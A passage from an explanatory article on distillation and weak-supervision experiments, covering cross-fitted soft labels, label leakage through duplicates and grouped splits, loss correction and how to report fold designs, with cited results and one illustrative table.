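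With cross-fitting, each supervisor is trained without the fold it labels, so $\delta^2$ depends only on the student. For many kinds of model, $\delta^2$ is about $d\ln n/n$, where $d$ measures the model's capacity. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, a student with a capacity of 10 and a supervisor with a capacity of 1,000. If the student reuses the supervisor's training data, $\delta^2$ is about $1{,}000 \times 9.2/10{,}000 = 0.92$. With five-fold cross-fitting, the bound counts only the 2,000 examples in one fold, but $\delta^2$ is still only about $10 \times 7.6/2{,}000 = 0.04$.

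A high upper bound doesn't prove that the student's error is large, so Dao and colleagues also construct a case where it is. Like Mitra's spiky curve, their supervisor passes through every recorded label, but its error on new examples goes to zero as the data grows. The student is the simplest possible model, which gives the same answer for every input. It learns by minimizing squared error on the logarithms of the supervisor's probabilities, a common choice in distillation.

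To put numbers on this, suppose every patient has an 80% chance of being ill. On its training examples, the supervisor gives "ill" a probability of 1 for 80% of patients and 0 for the rest. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so 0.001 replaces it, the minimum that Dao and colleagues used in their experiments on tabular data. The student then learns these averages:

| Class | Average log-probability the student learns | Correct value |
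|---|---|---|
| Ill | $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-6.9) = -1.4$ | $\ln 0.8 = -0.2$ |
| Healthy | $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times (-6.9) = -5.5$ | $\ln 0.2 = -1.6$ |

After softmax, the student gives every patient a 98% chance of being ill instead of 80%. More data doesn't help, because the averages stay the same. With cross-fitting, the supervisors' labels and the student's answer both approach 80% as the data grows.

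The example depends on the loss, however. Even with in-sample labels, a student that minimises ordinary cross-entropy would learn the average of the probabilities themselves. That average is 80%, the same value a student would learn from the recorded labels.

Cross-fitting doesn't help if the supervisor is too simple or has trained too little, because its labels are then wrong on old and new examples alike. For this, Dao and colleagues add a *loss correction*, which moves the student's target for each class toward the recorded label:

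$$\text{target} = \ln\hat{p} + \gamma\,(y-\hat{p})$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. In theory, setting $\gamma = 1/\hat{p}$ removes most of the supervisor's bias. But if the supervisor gives the recorded class a probability of 1%, the correction adds 99 to a log probability of −4.6, and a few such examples can make training unstable. Dao and colleagues therefore use a smaller $\gamma$. The correction deliberately makes each target depend on the example's own recorded label again, and $\gamma$ controls how much.

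The researchers tested cross-fitting and loss correction where they expected them to matter. On FICO, a credit dataset, the supervisor was a random forest of 500 trees and the students were forests of 1 to 40 trees. Cross-fitting with ten folds raised the students' AUC by up to 4 percentage points compared with in-sample labels. On CIFAR-10, a small network learned from supervisors of five depths. To make the supervisors overfit, the researchers turned off the usual data augmentation (random flipping and cropping). Cross-fitting and loss correction together then raised accuracy by up to 1.5%, mostly because of cross-fitting, which helped most with the deepest supervisors.

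These gains are therefore closer to a best case than to what an ordinary project should expect. In Stanton and colleagues' experiment, reused images even produced a more accurate student than new images did.

The case for cross-fitting is stronger when the supervisor's input includes the labels it is meant to predict. Tanna and colleagues used supervisors that read a whole table of labelled examples as part of their input for each prediction. If the example to be labelled is in that table, the supervisor can look up its label. On a typical five-class task, these supervisors gave the recorded class more than 99.9% of the probability when the example was in the table, but spread substantial probability over two or three classes when it wasn't.

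Boosted trees trained on five-fold labels from one such supervisor reached an average AUC of 0.882 on 153 datasets, compared with 0.872 when trained on the recorded labels. But in a test on five small datasets, simple neural networks did better with the recorded labels, at 0.863 compared with 0.829. Out-of-sample soft labels are more informative than in-sample ones, but they aren't always better than the recorded labels.

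With five-fold labels, Tran and colleagues improved their students in five of six comparisons, by up to 3 points. They didn't train students on in-sample labels, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from cross-fitting.

### When random folds fail

Cross-fitting only works if a supervisor has learned nothing specific about the examples it labels. Suppose the 10,000 examples are really 5,000 photographs that each appear twice. With five random folds, a photograph's copy has an 80% chance of being in a different fold, and so in the training data of the supervisor that labels the photograph. If each photograph appears three times, the supervisor has a 96% chance of having trained on at least one of the other copies. Nearly all of the labels would then be in-sample, although the procedure looks correct.

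This can also happen with examples that aren't identical, such as questions that share a premise, scans of one patient, or reviews by one author. A *grouped split* prevents it by keeping each group of related examples in a single fold. If the dataset doesn't record the groups, researchers have to search for near copies. Tran and colleagues removed every passage from their general training text that matched test material exactly or shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with it.

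Grouping can also be too strict. If a hospital will use a supervisor to label new scans from patients in the training data, keeping all of a patient's scans in one fold will make the labels worse than they would be in practice. The split should hold out whatever will be new to the supervisor when it is used.

Roth measured how much duplicates can inflate a model's test score by adding copies of test examples to the training data at three rates and comparing the AUC with that of the same model without the copies. The figures below are the average increase in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets, so a value of 1 means the average increase was as large as its typical variation between datasets.

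| Algorithm | 5% duplicates | 10% duplicates | 30% duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Single decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Duplicates increased AUC more for algorithms that can memorize single examples. An unrestricted decision tree can store every training example, while naive Bayes and logistic regression mostly fit broad trends, so a copied example hardly changes their predictions. The difference between the increases for decision trees and logistic regression grew from 0.011 AUC with 5% duplicates to 0.064 with 30%.

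The study's tasks all had two classes, and none of its models was a neural network. Roth predicts that networks without regularization would be affected at least as much as random forests. The study measured test scores, not student models, but a supervisor that labels copies of its training examples will look too accurate in the same way.

Researchers sometimes create the duplicates themselves. When one class is rare, they often copy its examples until the classes are balanced. Doing this before splitting the data raised the AUC by 0.247 in datasets of 50 examples and by 0.069 in datasets of 2,000. Using blends of similar examples instead of exact copies was no safer.

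There is less evidence on groups. In Roth's one test, on predicting clicks on advertisements, random folds gave an AUC about 0.01 higher than folds that kept each advertisement together. Public datasets usually lack such identifiers, so the effect may well be larger for medical or customer records. Time can cause the same problem. On 14 datasets with real dates, random folds overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average compared with training on the past and testing on the future.

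### What an experimenter should report

To judge the split, readers need to know how many folds there were, which examples each supervisor trained on and which it labelled, which examples the researchers kept together, and how they searched for near copies. They also need to know whether anything else about the supervisor, such as its lower layers or its stopping point, depended on labels from the transfer set.

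If the supervisor's labels are out-of-sample and the transfer and test sets contain the same kind of examples, its calibration errors on the two sets should match about as closely as its accuracies do. With cross-fitting, each accuracy and calibration error should be an average over all the supervisors.

The folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent and margins of error need care. Roth found that the usual 95% interval, which divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds, contained the right value only 55% of the time. Leaving out that division raised the coverage to about 87%.

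**A comparison of both kinds of label.** It would be misleading to compare cross-fitted labels with those of a supervisor trained on all 10,000 examples, because that supervisor has also had more training data. A fairer comparison needs no extra supervisors. Each of the five labels the fold it left out and also one of the folds it trained on, arranged so that every example gets one label of each kind. Two students then train on the same 10,000 examples, one with each set of labels. Invented results might look like this, with a strong ceiling of 86%:

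| | Out-of-sample labels | In-sample labels | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' accuracy | 71% | 97% | 70% |
| Supervisors' expected calibration error | 12 points | 1 point | 13 points |
| Student's test accuracy | 76% | 84% | |
| PGR | 0.38 | 0.88 | |

The supervisors are about as accurate and as well calibrated on the folds they left out as on the test set, so there is no sign of a leak. The students differ only in the labels they trained on, so the difference of 0.50 in PGR comes from supervisors labeling examples whose answers they were trained on.
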